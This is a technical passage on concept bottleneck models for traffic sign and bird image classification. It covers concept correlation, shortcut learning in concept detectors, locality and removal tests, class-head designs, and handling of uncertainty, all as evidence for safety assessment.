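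*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* reports a harsher test, with rows learned from data instead of written by hand. The researchers moved up to half of the concept scores to the other side of 0.5. On birds, skin lesions and everyday objects, picking the class with the nearest row stayed more accurate than logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the concepts for each class. This is probably because an error in a heavily weighted concept can change the sum a lot, whereas every concept counts equally towards the distance.

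A longer concept list can also make a classifier more robust. In *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026), models with 36 concepts could generally be proven to withstand more flipped concepts than models with 27. Models also tended to be more robust when their classes resembled each other less.

### Errors that occur together

Unlike random flips, the errors of real detectors are often correlated. Dietterich and Bakiri therefore require the columns of a good code to differ from one another, as the rows do. If two columns are nearly the same, or nearly opposite, the detectors trained on them tend to make the same mistakes.

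On a triangular sign, one of the two triangle concepts is present exactly when the other is absent, so a single error can flip both. If a distorted picture makes a yield sign look like an upward triangle, the nearest rows in the table are those of the 14 warning signs with one symbol. A distance of 3 then gives little more protection than a distance of 2.

Yield is also the only sign in GTSRB with a downward triangle, so a detector for this concept could learn to recognise any triangle without a symbol. It would then respond to a roadwork sign with a faded symbol, and if the detector for upward triangles responded as well, the nearest row would again be yield. Kronenberger and Haselhoff had a similar problem with the priority road sign, the only one that is square and yellow. They generated artificial signs, including squares in other colours, until about 39% of their data was synthetic.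 A team could likewise generate downward triangles with symbols on them.

Kumoi and colleagues calculate how much a given distance between rows reduces the error rate when the detectors' errors are related. Their detectors separate arbitrary groups of classes instead of recognising named concepts, but the mathematics depends only on the table and the noise in the detectors' scores. They prove that when the noise is independent across detectors, a large distance is necessary and sufficient for an error rate close to the best achievable. Noise that affects all detectors equally cancels out when the class head compares rows with the same number of 1s.

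Increasing the distance between rows helps only up to a limit if some of the noise is tied to the class, so that several detectors misjudge the same class together. For a table in which all rows are *d* apart and have equally many 1s, the effective distance is *d* / (*s* + *cd*/2), where *s* is the variance of each detector's own noise and *c* is the variance of the noise tied to each class. With *s* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.2, a distance of 6 gives an effective distance of 5, a distance of 24 gives only 8, and no table can exceed 10. In experiments with photographs, accuracy stopped improving noticeably beyond a moderate distance when there were more classes, while tables with a smallest distance of 1 did worse as the number of classes grew.

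Some images produce too many concept errors for any realistic table to correct. Costa de Araujo and colleagues show a badly degraded photograph of an ice warning sign for which their model got seven concepts wrong and returned "keep right". To guarantee that seven errors could be corrected, every pair of rows would have to differ in at least 15 positions.

### One vector for every photograph of a sign

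GTSRB comes with class labels but no concept labels. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, 2023) assigned its 43 concepts to the classes, and the later studies of traffic signs did the same. As in CUB, every photograph of a class therefore has the same concept vector, even if part of the sign is hidden.

The labels come from the table, so no labelled image can contradict it. No two rows are the same, so a fully correct concept vector always identifies the class. Costa de Araujo and colleagues found no test image with all concepts right and the class wrong, which confirmed that their class head had learned the table. Their test could not show whether the table matches what is visible in each photograph.

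With such labels, a detector that correctly finds no symbol on a snow-covered roadwork sign is marked wrong. A model that recognises the class can reach 100% concept accuracy by looking up that class's row in the table, without examining any individual feature. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* makes this point about birds.

CUB also has labels for individual photographs, so the mismatch can be measured. The species-level labels agree with the photograph labels for only about 82% of image-concept pairs, and for about 84% when the annotator was certain. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator saw a feature that the species label lists as absent, for instance because males and females look different. Such disagreements should be rare for traffic signs, since signs of one class have a standard design. A class such as "pedestrian" has no single row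 that fits all its members. In the other disagreements, the annotator did not see a feature that the species label lists as present. These are more relevant to traffic signs, since dirt, shadow and branches hide symbols too.

Calculating the corresponding figure for GTSRB requires labelling individual photographs. A team doesn't need to label all 50,000, but it should label a sample of test images and the concepts on which dangerous confusions depend, such as the construction symbol and the digit 1.

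Assigning labels by class also determines which concepts ever appear separately in the data. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher tested whether a detector relies on a concept other than its own by comparing its accuracy on images that show both concepts or neither with its accuracy on images that show only one. The 43 concepts form 903 pairs, but GTSRB had the images needed for this comparison for only 18.

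## Training the concept detectors and testing what they have learned

The training labels for a concept detector show whether the concept is present in an image, but not where. The detector can therefore reduce its training error by using any pattern that reliably accompanies the concept. Ordinary test images usually contain the same pattern, so high test accuracy doesn't show whether the detector uses the concept or the pattern. To find out, a tester has to alter images or look for ones in which the concept appears without the pattern.

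### Bill concepts without a bill

In their 2023 study of concept correlation, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher trained a network on the 112 bird concepts of the CUB dataset and tested it on a photograph of a bird. The network gave high scores to the concepts of a black bill, an all-purpose bill shape and a bill shorter than the head. All three scores stayed high after the researchers erased the bill, and two stayed high even when the whole head was missing. The network must have relied on something else in the picture that usually accompanies such bills.

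Concept correlation is the tendency of two concepts to appear together in the data. The researchers measure it with a coefficient that is 1 if two concepts always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if every image shows exactly one of them. In CUB, a blue forehead and a blue crown are among the most strongly correlated concepts. In GTSRB, the octagon and the stop symbol have a correlation of 1.

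Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, calculate how accurate a detector can be if it ignores its own concept and uses only others. In their analysis, the detector has *s* cues, such as "the sign is an octagon". Each cue occurs in at least a share *β* of the images and, when it occurs, gives the right value for the ignored concept with probability at least 1 − *α*. They conclude that some detector has an error rate of at most *α* + (1 − *β*)^*s*. The second term is the chance that no cue occurs, calculated as if the cues were independent. With *α* = 0.01, *β* = 0.5 and seven cues, the detector would be wrong on less than 2% of images without using its own concept.

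### Removing, pointing and comparing

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher propose three tests to use alongside accuracy. One of them, concept removal, repeats the bill experiment on many images. The tester takes the images in which the detector correctly found the concept, removes the concept from each, and counts how often the detector's output changes to "absent". The test requires no knowledge of the network's inner workings, but someone usually has to edit each real photograph by hand.

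The pointing game uses a saliency map, which estimates how much each pixel influenced the output. The detector scores a hit if the most influential pixel lies inside the concept's outline. Someone has to draw these outlines, and saliency maps are known to mislead, so the researchers advise against relying on this test alone.

The comparison test measures a detector's accuracy on two groups of images, those that show both concepts or neither and those that show only one. It doesn't require edits or outlines. A detector that has learned its own concept should be about equally accurate on both groups. If it relies on the other concept instead, it will do well on the first group and badly on the second. The test set must include images with both concepts, with neither, and with each one alone.

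In CUB, 5,095 of the 6,216 concept pairs met this condition. The more strongly two concepts were correlated, the less accurate the network was on birds that had only one of them.

### What 18 testable pairs mean for an assessor

Of the 903 concept pairs in GTSRB, 18 can be tested, and only two of these have a correlation above 0.6. The other pairs lack the necessary images. Many symbols occur on a single type of sign, so they never appear without its shape and colours. Other concepts, such as a digit and a bicycle, never occur together.

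The comparison test's finding of no serious problem in GTSRB therefore doesn't apply to the other 885 pairs. Some of these are harmless, since a bicycle can't stand in for a digit that never appears with it. But they also include the pairs with perfect correlation, where a stand-in works best. An assessor should ask which pairs the developers could not test, and which of those could lead to a dangerous confusion. The developers have to make the missing images for those pairs, such as an octagon without the word "stop" and the word on a round sign. Standard sign designs make such images easy to draw, although a detector that passes on drawings may still fail on photographs.

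Even a testable pair can give an unclear result. The digits 1 and 2 had the highest correlation of the 18 pairs, at 0.64. They appear together only on the 120 sign, while the 1 appears alone on the 100 sign and the 2 on the 20 sign. In the comparison test, the output for digit 1 looked sound because it was about equally accurate on both groups of images. Yet when the researchers erased the 1 from a sign, the outputs for both digits barely changed, whereas erasing the 2 changed both.

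The researchers suspect that features that a comparison of two concepts cannot capture also influenced the outputs. One may be the number of digits, because in GTSRB the 1 occurs only on three-digit signs. A detector could respond to the tighter lettering on these signs, which remains after the 1 is erased. If a car misreads a sign and its log contains "digit 1 present", the investigator can't assume that the network responded to a 1.

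### Shapes with a known correlation

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher generated pictures of 3D objects to study the effect under controlled conditions. A full dataset has 10,000 images, each with two to four objects of random size, colour and material. The concepts are six shapes: cube, sphere, cylinder, cone, torus (a ring) and icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). They could set the correlation between any two shapes and also generate a test set without correlations, which is rarely available with real data.

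As the correlation between torus and icosphere in the training data increased, accuracy for the torus on the uncorrelated test set stayed high. Accuracy for the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at a lower correlation with less training data. The network seems to have learned to detect the torus, the easier shape, and used it to predict both.

This also let the researchers check whether their tests could detect a known problem. They used a network that they knew had trouble with icospheres, trained on half the data at a correlation of 0.89. Concept removal, the pointing game and the comparison test all revealed the problem, but accuracy on a test set with the same correlation did not. This is encouraging, though it covers only one network and one pair of shapes.

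The researchers then trained networks on each of the 15 possible pairs at a correlation of 1, so the two shapes always appeared together. With torus and icosphere, the network reached 99.5% accuracy for the torus but only 43.1% for the icosphere, which is worse than guessing. With cube and sphere, it learned neither shape properly, reaching 66.1% for the cube and 78.4% for the sphere.

The correlation also reduced accuracy for shapes outside the pair. When cubes always appeared with cones, accuracy fell to 45.1% for cubes and to 80.7% for cylinders, which were not correlated with anything. According to the researchers, cubes and cylinders look somewhat alike, so a network normally learns some features for both. If it can detect cubes by the cones next to them, it never learns these features and gets worse at detecting cylinders too. Testing only the correlated concepts is therefore not enough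 for a shared concept layer.

### Separate networks and a weighted loss

Training one network per concept largely removed these side effects. In the experiment with cubes and cones, accuracy for cylinders rose by 18.3 percentage points to 99.0%. But accuracy for cubes stayed at 45%, and the separate icosphere network did no better than the shared one when every icosphere came with a torus. A separate network protects a concept from shortcuts learned for other concepts, but it can't distinguish two concepts that always appear together in its training data.

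To separate two correlated concepts, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher gave more weight in the training loss to images that show only one of them. If the concepts are two shapes that each appear in half of the images, a correlation of 0.94 means that only about 3% of images show one shape without the other. Counting each of these images 14 times raises their share of the total weight from 3% to about 30%, so the network can no longer keep its loss low while misclassifying them.

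With this weight, accuracy for the icosphere rose from 71.9% to 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94. For cubes correlated with cones, a weight of 18 raised accuracy from 75.6% to 83.2%. At correlations just below 0.9, the gains were smaller but final accuracy was higher, at 97.0% for the icosphere and 95.2% for the cube.

These results show that weighting can help, but a team with real data would find it harder to apply. The researchers compared weights on the uncorrelated test set, which such a team usually lacks. Their data also contained only one correlated pair at a time, whereas real data has many, and an image that separates one pair may reinforce another. At a correlation of 1, as with the octagon and the stop symbol, no image shows one without the other, so weighting can't help and the team needs new data.

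### Modules that fail together

The icosphere result matters more for a safety case than the gain from weighting. The icosphere network shared no weights with any other network and still learned the wrong shape, because the error came from the data. Modules trained separately on the same images can therefore fail together.

Suppose two modules each miss their concept on 1% of images. If their errors are independent, both miss on one image in 10,000. But if they rely on the same cue, both miss whenever that cue is hidden, which can be one image in 100. A safety argument that multiplies the two error rates would then underestimate the rate of joint misses by a factor of 100. For example, if the modules for the octagon and the stop symbol have both learned to detect the octagon, snow along the edge of the sign could disable both, even if the word is still readable. On a clear day, the two modules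 would seem to confirm each other, although both would be detecting the same octagon.

Developers can measure how often two modules are wrong on the same image and compare this with the product of their error rates, which is the rate expected if their errors were independent. Tests on ordinary images will underestimate shared errors if a cue that both modules rely on is nearly always visible, so developers should repeat the test with the suspected cue covered. Training the modules on images from different sources can reduce shared errors, and so can using a different method for one of them, such as measuring the border's colour directly.

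### Repairing four traffic sign modules

Heidemann and colleagues also used new data to repair four weak traffic sign modules. The classifier's modules had a mean balanced accuracy of 97.55%, and they chose four that scored below 96% and whose symbols also appeared in at least one foreign collection. They trained each module ten times with the additional signs and ten times without them.

| Symbol | Balanced accuracy, GTSRB only | Balanced accuracy, with added signs | Test images showing the symbol |
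|---|---|---|---|
| Exclamation mark | 91.05% ± 1.67 | 95.52% ± 1.17 | 390 |
| Arrow to the bottom left | 84.45% ± 3.15 | 89.17% ± 5.82 | 90 |
| Left curve | 93.73% ± 10.43 | 96.75% ± 7.06 | 60 |
| Roundabout arrows | 95.67% ± 2.76 | 97.58% ± 1.22 | 90 |

The numbers after "±" are standard deviations across the ten runs. Some of the gains come from very few images. Images with the symbol count for half of the balanced accuracy, so if false alarms stay the same, finding another 2% of the symbols raises it by one point. The gain for the exclamation mark then means about 35 more signs found out of 390, and the gain for the left curve means three or four more out of 60.

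The whole classifier's accuracy rose from 97.66% to 97.83%, or 17 more correct signs in 10,000, which is weak evidence for a safety case. The researchers don't report how much this gain varies between training runs, although the accuracy of the left-curve module alone varied by about ten points. They also used the same test images to choose the weak modules and to measure the improvement, which tends to make a repair look better than it is.

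A team would need new test images of the signs that are dangerous to miss before it could claim that such a repair made a car safer. It should also repeat the removal test. Foreign signs may make shortcuts harder to learn by showing a symbol with different shapes or colours, but higher accuracy on GTSRB doesn't show that they did.

### Covering the concept and covering something else

Raman and colleagues test for locality, the idea that a detector should use only the part of the image that determines its concept. They change other parts of the image and measure how far the detector's score moves on a scale from 0 to 1.

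In their harshest test, a search algorithm can change anything outside the relevant region to move a concept's score as far as possible. If *g*ⱼ(*x*) is the score for concept *j* on image *x*, the test measures the largest value of |*g*ⱼ(*x*′) − *g*ⱼ(*x*)| over all images *x*′ that match *x* inside the region, averaged over the concepts. The researchers used simple pictures in which each position held a square or a triangle, chosen independently, so no shape could be predicted from the others. Networks with three to seven layers all learned the task perfectly, yet the algorithm could move their scores by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 with seven layers. The depth of the network affected these shifts more than its number of weights did.

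The altered images may not resemble anything a camera would record, so this result is more relevant to deliberate tampering than to ordinary driving. Masking is closer to dirt or a branch in front of a sign. A good detector should respond much more when the relevant part of an image is covered than when an unrelated part is. A seven-layer network did this on the simple pictures, where its score moved by 0.500 when the researchers covered the relevant shape and by 0.052 when they covered an unrelated one. On CUB, however, covering the relevant part of the bird moved the score by 0.113 and covering an unrelated part moved it by 0.107. In one example, hiding the tail hardly changed the score for tail colour.

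A further test compares real images that share one concept but differ in others. The score for the shared concept should be similar in all the images. In the simple pictures, the largest difference in this score fell to 0.06 once the training data contained half of the available concept combinations, and on CUB it fell to 0.14. The researchers therefore recommend large datasets with many concept combinations. This recommendation also supports adding foreign traffic signs.

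Their advice to use models that represent concepts in more detail is less convincing. They mention concept embedding models, which describe each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score, and probabilistic models, which describe it by a distribution. On CUB, a concept embedding model's scores moved by 0.035 for relevant masks and 0.034 for irrelevant ones, and a probabilistic model's by 0.008 and 0.007. The scores are therefore stable even when the concept disappears. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* interprets this as a sign that the models are insensitive to the concept, and confirms it with its own test, in which blurring the relevant part lowered a concept embedding model's score by only 0.034 on average but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. In *Measuring What Matters*, a probabilistic model had learned nearly identical representations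 of "present" and "absent" for a concept that its detector couldn't recognise.

### Birds with one feature changed

Covering a feature shows whether the detector responds to its absence. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) replaced features instead. They used an image generator to make 38,400 pictures of birds, each with one feature changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. People identified the new feature correctly 94.0% of the time.

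An independently trained concept bottleneck model had 95.9% accuracy for such features on ordinary CUB images. On the altered birds, it detected the new feature in only 40.8% of cases, and in about half of all cases it still reported the feature that had been removed. A concept embedding model did best among the concept bottleneck models tested, detecting 45.7% of the new features. Bader and colleagues conclude that these models infer concepts from the species they recognise. The artificial style of the pictures is unlikely to fully explain these errors, because an ordinary classifier recognised generated pictures of all 33 species without error.

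The version with one network per concept found the new feature in 0.39% of cases and never output the old one. It output "absent" for nearly everything, so never outputting the old feature isn't evidence that it had learned to notice when a feature is missing. It still reached 78.3% accuracy on ordinary CUB images, because most birds lack most of the listed features. A detector that always outputs "absent" has a balanced accuracy of 50%, so developers should report that measure instead. The result is poor evidence against separate networks in general, since the traffic sign modules did well on balanced accuracy.

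### Remedies of 2025 and 2026

In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) point out that ordinary training does not tie a concept to a place in the image. They compare ten designs on six properties, including resistance to leakage and correct behaviour when part of an image is covered, and none of the designs has all six.

Better labels are one way to tie a concept score to the right part of the image. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* describes a network that bases each concept score on a single 33-pixel-wide patch of the image, so the researchers could see which patch it had used. When they trained it with one set of labels per species, the patch was in the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The network often scored body concepts from the head, which is the best clue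 to the species. With labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, though still only 8% for tail concepts. GTSRB also has one set of labels per class, so a network trained on it could score a roadwork sign's other concepts from the construction symbol.

Labels for each photograph did not solve the problem of altered birds. In tests by Bader and colleagues, a model trained independently with these labels stopped detecting the old feature more often (73.6% instead of 51.6%) but detected the new one less often (32.8% instead of 40.8%).

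Small patches prevent a concept detector from using shortcuts elsewhere in the image, but they also exclude information needed to detect some concepts. In the audit, average concept accuracy was 95.8% for a network that could use the whole image, 90.4% with patches 33 pixels wide, and 76.2% with patches 9 pixels wide. A modular model could use a different patch size for each concept, such as a small patch for a digit and the whole image for the shape of the sign.

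Other designs let people inspect what a detector has learned. The model in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) divides an image into parts, matches each part to the most similar learned example and takes the concept values from that example. A person can view the examples and check whether their concepts fit. The method depends on a good division into parts, but according to the CUB audit, it treats the whole image as one part on CUB. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) assigns one typical image feature to each concept and uses large pretrained networks to find the matching region. This improved localisation at a similar classification accuracy, but the detector can inherit the pretrained networks' mistakes about a concept.

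Swapping parts between models is an easier check because it requires no edited images. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) combines the concept detector of one trained model with the class head of another that uses the same concept list. A large loss of accuracy suggests that the original detector and head had adapted to each other and that the concept outputs don't represent the concepts they are named after. The test can't expose a shortcut that both models share, such as recognising the stop symbol by the sign's octagonal shape.

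Correlation also affects audits of finished networks, where the direction for "red" can point partly towards "triangle". *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty, ‖*CC*ᵀ − *I*‖², to the loss used to find the directions. Each row of *C* is one concept's direction, scaled to length 1, and *I* is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero if all directions are at right angles, and two directions with a cosine of 0.6 add 2 × 0.6² = 0.72. On portraits where beards and neckties often occur together, and on artificial birds with correlated beaks and tails, the directions became almost perpendicular and still separated images with and without each concept nearly as well as before. Too large a penalty would produce perpendicular directions that no longer match their concepts, so the researchers monitor both the angles and the match. The method gives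 an auditor a cleaner measurement but leaves the network unchanged, so a stop detector that responds to octagons will still do so.

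## Learning the mapping from concepts to classes

The design of the class head affects how many concept errors the classifier can tolerate and whether a reviewer can check the decision rule by reading it or only by testing it.

### Tables, trees and forests

The simplest class head needs no training. It picks the row of the engineer's table nearest to the detected concepts, a method known as nearest-centroid matching. Let *c*ₖ be the detected value of concept *k*, between 0 and 1, and *t*ₖ the 0 or 1 in a class's row. The distance to that class is

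*d* = Σₖ |*c*ₖ − *t*ₖ|

With hard concepts, this is the Hamming distance. A reviewer can read the whole rule from the table and list how much each concept added to the distance for any image.

A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests, such as whether the score for the construction symbol is above 0.5. During training, an algorithm tries every concept and threshold, keeps the test that best separates the classes, and repeats this within each resulting group. The Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. A group split evenly among four classes has an impurity of 0.75, and a test that splits it into two groups of two classes each lowers this to 0.5.

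Each path through the tree is an if-then rule that a reviewer can read, but it may use very few concepts. In GTSRB, only roadwork signs have the construction symbol, so a tree can return "roadwork" after testing one concept. If the detector wrongly finds this symbol on a stop sign, the tree never tests for the octagonal shape or the red colour. Nearest-centroid matching would still return "stop", because only one concept differs from the stop sign's row.

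A random forest trains many decision trees on random samples of the data, chooses each tree's tests from random subsets of the concepts, and combines the trees' votes. If a wrong concept causes one tree to misclassify an input, the other trees can outvote it. But a tree needs at least 42 tests to separate 43 classes, so a forest of 100 trees has about 4,200 or more, which is too many for a reviewer to follow.

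### The comparison on traffic signs

Heidemann and colleagues compared these three heads on the GTSRB test images, using the outputs of their 44 concept modules.

| Class accuracy with | Nearest centroid | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts | 96.01% | 96.27% ± 0.01 | 96.53% ± 0.23 |
| Soft concepts | 97.66% | 96.10% ± 0.11 | 97.04% ± 0.09 |

The nearest-centroid head, the only one without training, gave the best result. One reason is that traffic regulations already define the mapping, so there is little to learn. If every concept score is on the correct side of 0.5, the correct row is the nearest, because in every column where another row differs, the score is closer to the correct row's entry. Each sign that this head misclassified must therefore have had at least one concept score on the wrong side. A trained head could do better only by learning to compensate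 for the detectors' typical errors.

With hard concepts, the trained heads seem to have done this to a small extent. When a missed symbol leaves several rows equally close, a trained head can favour the most likely class. Soft concepts break many of these ties without training. They help a tree less because each split only tests whether a score is above a threshold, so scores of 0.01 and 0.49 may be treated the same. Soft scores can also carry information that isn't part of the concept's meaning, so better use of the concepts may not explain all of the 1.65 percentage point gain.

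The standard deviations measure only the variation from retraining the heads. All six figures appear to depend on one set of concept modules, and a different set could change the ranking of heads that are half a point apart. A fixed table also has a practical advantage that accuracy does not measure, because it stays valid when the team replaces a module, while a head that has learned the old module's errors may need retraining.

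*Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes an ordinary network in its GTSRB experiment, which Heidemann and colleagues did not do in theirs. The ordinary network and a concept-based classifier with hand-written rules both reached 99.94%, so the rules did not measurably reduce accuracy in this experiment. A concept bottleneck model with a linear head reached 99.81%. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because Chen and colleagues divided 39,209 photographs into training and test sets themselves. GTSRB contains series of photographs of the same physical sign, so a random division would put near-copies of training images into the test set.

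### Linear layers and small neural networks

Most concept bottleneck models use a linear layer, according to Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers. For each class, this head computes the score

*s* = *b* + Σₖ *w*ₖ*c*ₖ

and returns the class with the highest score. Training sets the weights *w*ₖ and the constant *b*. With 44 concepts and 43 classes, there are 1,892 weights and 43 constants.

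Nearest-centroid matching is a special case of a linear layer, in which the table supplies weights that are all 0 or 1. Because *t*ₖ is 0 or 1, |*c*ₖ − *t*ₖ| equals *c*ₖ + *t*ₖ − 2*t*ₖ*c*ₖ, and the first term is the same for every class. The nearest row is therefore the one with the largest Σₖ *t*ₖ*c*ₖ − *n*/2, where *n* is the number of 1s in the row. Training the weights can give more weight to reliable or distinctive concepts, which makes the result more sensitive to errors in them.

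A reviewer can easily misread a single weight, because adding the same number to the weight of "red border" for every class shifts all the scores equally and changes no decision. A large weight for "red border" in the yield class therefore doesn't help distinguish yield from roadwork if roadwork has the same weight. A reviewer learns more by comparing the weights of two classes that would be dangerous to confuse.

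A linear layer cannot represent every rule. Suppose a class requires exactly one of two arrows. The score would have to be positive for the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which implies *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0, and negative for (0, 0) and (1, 1), which implies *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* < 0. A small neural network can represent this rule because it has a hidden layer between the concepts and the classes. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the concepts and typically replaces negative results with 0, and a second linear layer combines the units' outputs.

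The hidden units have no names, so a reviewer has to test such a head instead of reading it. Testing all 2⁴⁴ hard concept vectors, about 17.6 trillion, is impractical. But only 991 vectors differ from a given class's row in at most two concepts, or 42,613 for all 43 classes, and a computer can test these quickly. The results show exactly which errors in one or two concepts turn one sign into another. The same test works for trees, forests and linear layers.

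### Extracting rules from a network

In *Logic Explained Networks*, Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021) try to combine a neural network's flexibility with readable rules. They train a network on the concepts and then extract a logical formula for each class. They run the available concept vectors through the network and round both the inputs and the outputs to 0 or 1. They then turn each distinct vector for which the network outputs the class into a list of conditions joined by "and", and join the lists with "or" to form the formula.

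For the rule "exactly one of two concepts", the scores (0.2, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.3) round to (0, 1) and (1, 0). If the network accepts both, the formula is "(not *c*₁ and *c*₂) or (*c*₁ and not *c*₂)". With dozens of concepts, such formulas would be very long, so training also pushes unimportant weights towards zero. In one version, the μ network, the researchers remove weak concepts halfway through training. They divide the combined strength of the connections from each concept by the largest such value, and drop every concept whose result is below 0.5.

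One μ network learned to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Its rule for "even" was "not 1, not 3, not 5, not 7 and not 9". This rule is correct for any recognised digit, but it also classifies an input as even when the detectors find no digit. A test set of legible digits would not reveal this flaw, but a reviewer can notice it by reading the rule and add a requirement for at least one even digit.

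The extracted formulas don't always agree with the network. For birds, the μ network's formulas matched its decisions in 95.2% of cases. In a task that predicts whether intensive-care patients will survive, they matched in only 88.4%, so a reviewer who relied on the formulas to approve the network would have been wrong about its decision for more than one patient in nine. Using the formulas as the class head would remove the mismatch, but their accuracy was only 71.8%, compared with 80.0% for the network. The formulas also cover only the concept vectors that appear in the data, so they may not describe how the network responds to a rare combination of detector errors.

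Ciravegna and colleagues report that the μ network classified birds with 92.2% accuracy, compared with 81.6% for decision trees, and that its formulas had about 15 terms instead of 46. However, they limited the trees to five levels, which may have reduced the trees' accuracy. The μ network's formulas were also more consistent across repeated training runs, which matters if someone has to approve the rules again after every update.

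### Carrying uncertainty through to the class

Hard concepts hide how sure the detectors were. To keep this information, a class head can consider every possible concept vector *c* and weight the class it implies by the probability of that vector:

*p*(*y*|*x*) = Σ꜀ *p*(*y*|*c*) *p*(*c*|*x*)

Here, *p*(*c*|*x*) is the probability that image *x* has the concept vector *c*, and *p*(*y*|*c*) is the probability of class *y* given that vector. The formula assumes that the image contains no further information about the class once the concepts are known. Chen and colleagues also assume that the concepts are independent given the image, so *p*(*c*|*x*) is the product of the separate concept probabilities.

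Suppose the detectors are uncertain about only two concepts on a round blue sign. They give an arrow pointing straight ahead a probability of 0.9 and an arrow pointing right a probability of 0.6. If the two are independent, the probability of both arrows is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. With hard concepts, the head would return only "go straight or right", but the sum also gives "ahead only" a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

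Suppose a blurred sign probably shows only one arrow, whose direction is unclear. The last two columns compare the actual probabilities for this sign with those the independence assumption gives.

| Arrows present | Class | First sign | Blurred sign, actual | Blurred sign, assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight and right | Go straight or right | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Straight only | Ahead only | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
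| Right only | Turn right ahead | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Neither | No matching class | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

On the blurred sign, each arrow has a probability of 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55. Multiplying 0.55 by 0.55 gives about 0.30, so the head chooses the least likely of the three signs. This can happen even when both detectors are perfectly calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often the concept is present. Rounding both scores to 1 leads to the same mistake.

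Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, describe the same problem for a traffic light that is either red or green. Independent probabilities cannot express "one of the two, but it is unclear which". They also show that training can make this worse. If a model learns only from the rule that the two lights cannot both be on, it maximises 1 − *p*(red) × *p*(green). This is highest only when one probability is zero, so the model becomes certain that one light is off without any evidence.

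Traffic sign detectors avoid this training problem if they learn from labels for every concept, but they can still misjudge the blurred arrow. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) explains that independent probabilities are sufficient when the image fully determines every concept. They may be insufficient when something blocks part of the view, as often happens in driving. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) disputes the importance of this problem, using the same traffic light example.

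One remedy is to group mutually exclusive concepts. Chen and colleagues describe GTSRB signs by four attributes (colour, shape, symbol and text), and the probabilities of each attribute's values add up to 1. If "straight only", "right only" and "both" were values of one attribute, a detector could output 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 for the blurred sign. But the team could then no longer replace the detector for one arrow without affecting the other, which is a drawback for a modular model.

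The sum is easy to compute with a fixed table, because only 43 of the 17.6 trillion vectors match a class. Assuming independence, each class's probability is a product of 44 factors. Even if every detector gives the correct value a probability of 0.99, the correct class gets only 0.99⁴⁴, or about 0.64. Most of the remaining probability goes to vectors that match no class, and the engineer has to decide whether to rescale the class probabilities or treat this unmatched probability as a reason to abstain.

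A product is also sensitive to a single overconfident detector. If a detector assigns a probability of 0.001 to a concept that is present, it reduces the probability of the correct class a thousandfold, whereas the same error adds less than 1 to the nearest-centroid distance. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) therefore also uses vectors near each class, up to a radius of (*d* − 1)/2, rounded down, where *d* is the smallest distance between classes. This is the number of errors that nearest-centroid matching can always correct. The traffic sign table has a smallest distance of 1, so its radius would be zero.

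Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on the error in the class probabilities. They measure error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities. If their two assumptions hold, the average class error is at most the sum of the average attribute errors plus twice the error of the class head. With four attribute errors of 0.01 and a head error of 0.005, the average class error is at most 0.05. A team could use this limit to set an error target for each detector, although the team can only estimate the true probabilities from test data.

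### Learning the table or the rules from data

When no regulation defines the classes, a team can learn the table. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* describes a head that starts with a row of adjustable numbers between 0 and 1 for each class. Training moves each row closer to the concept vectors of its own class and further from those of other classes. Penalties push the numbers towards 0 or 1 and limit how many are 1s, and the numbers are rounded at the end. An expert can then review the rows like a hand-written table. A 0 means the concept counts against the class, so the expert also has to check for concepts that should make no difference.

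This head was almost as accurate as a linear one, at 76.0% versus 76.5% on birds, 64.8% versus 66.3% on skin lesions, and 99.0% versus 99.2% on everyday objects. It can also return a set of classes instead of one. The researchers measure how far images in a separate calibration set are from their correct rows and find the distance within which 95% of them fall. For a new image, the head returns every class within this distance. The set should contain the correct class at least 95% of the time if the new images are like the calibration images.

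For skin lesions, 94.4% of the sets contained the correct diagnosis, compared with 87.3% for the linear head, but the sets included an average of 3.4 of the five possible diagnoses. For birds, the head returned an empty set for 53.3% of the images, so the reported 95.0% set accuracy can cover only the rest. Across all the bird images, at most 46.7% of the sets contained the correct species, far below the guaranteed 95%. The bird classifier was much less accurate on test images than on training images, so the calibration images were probably too easy. Anyone checking such a guarantee for a safety case should count empty sets as misses.

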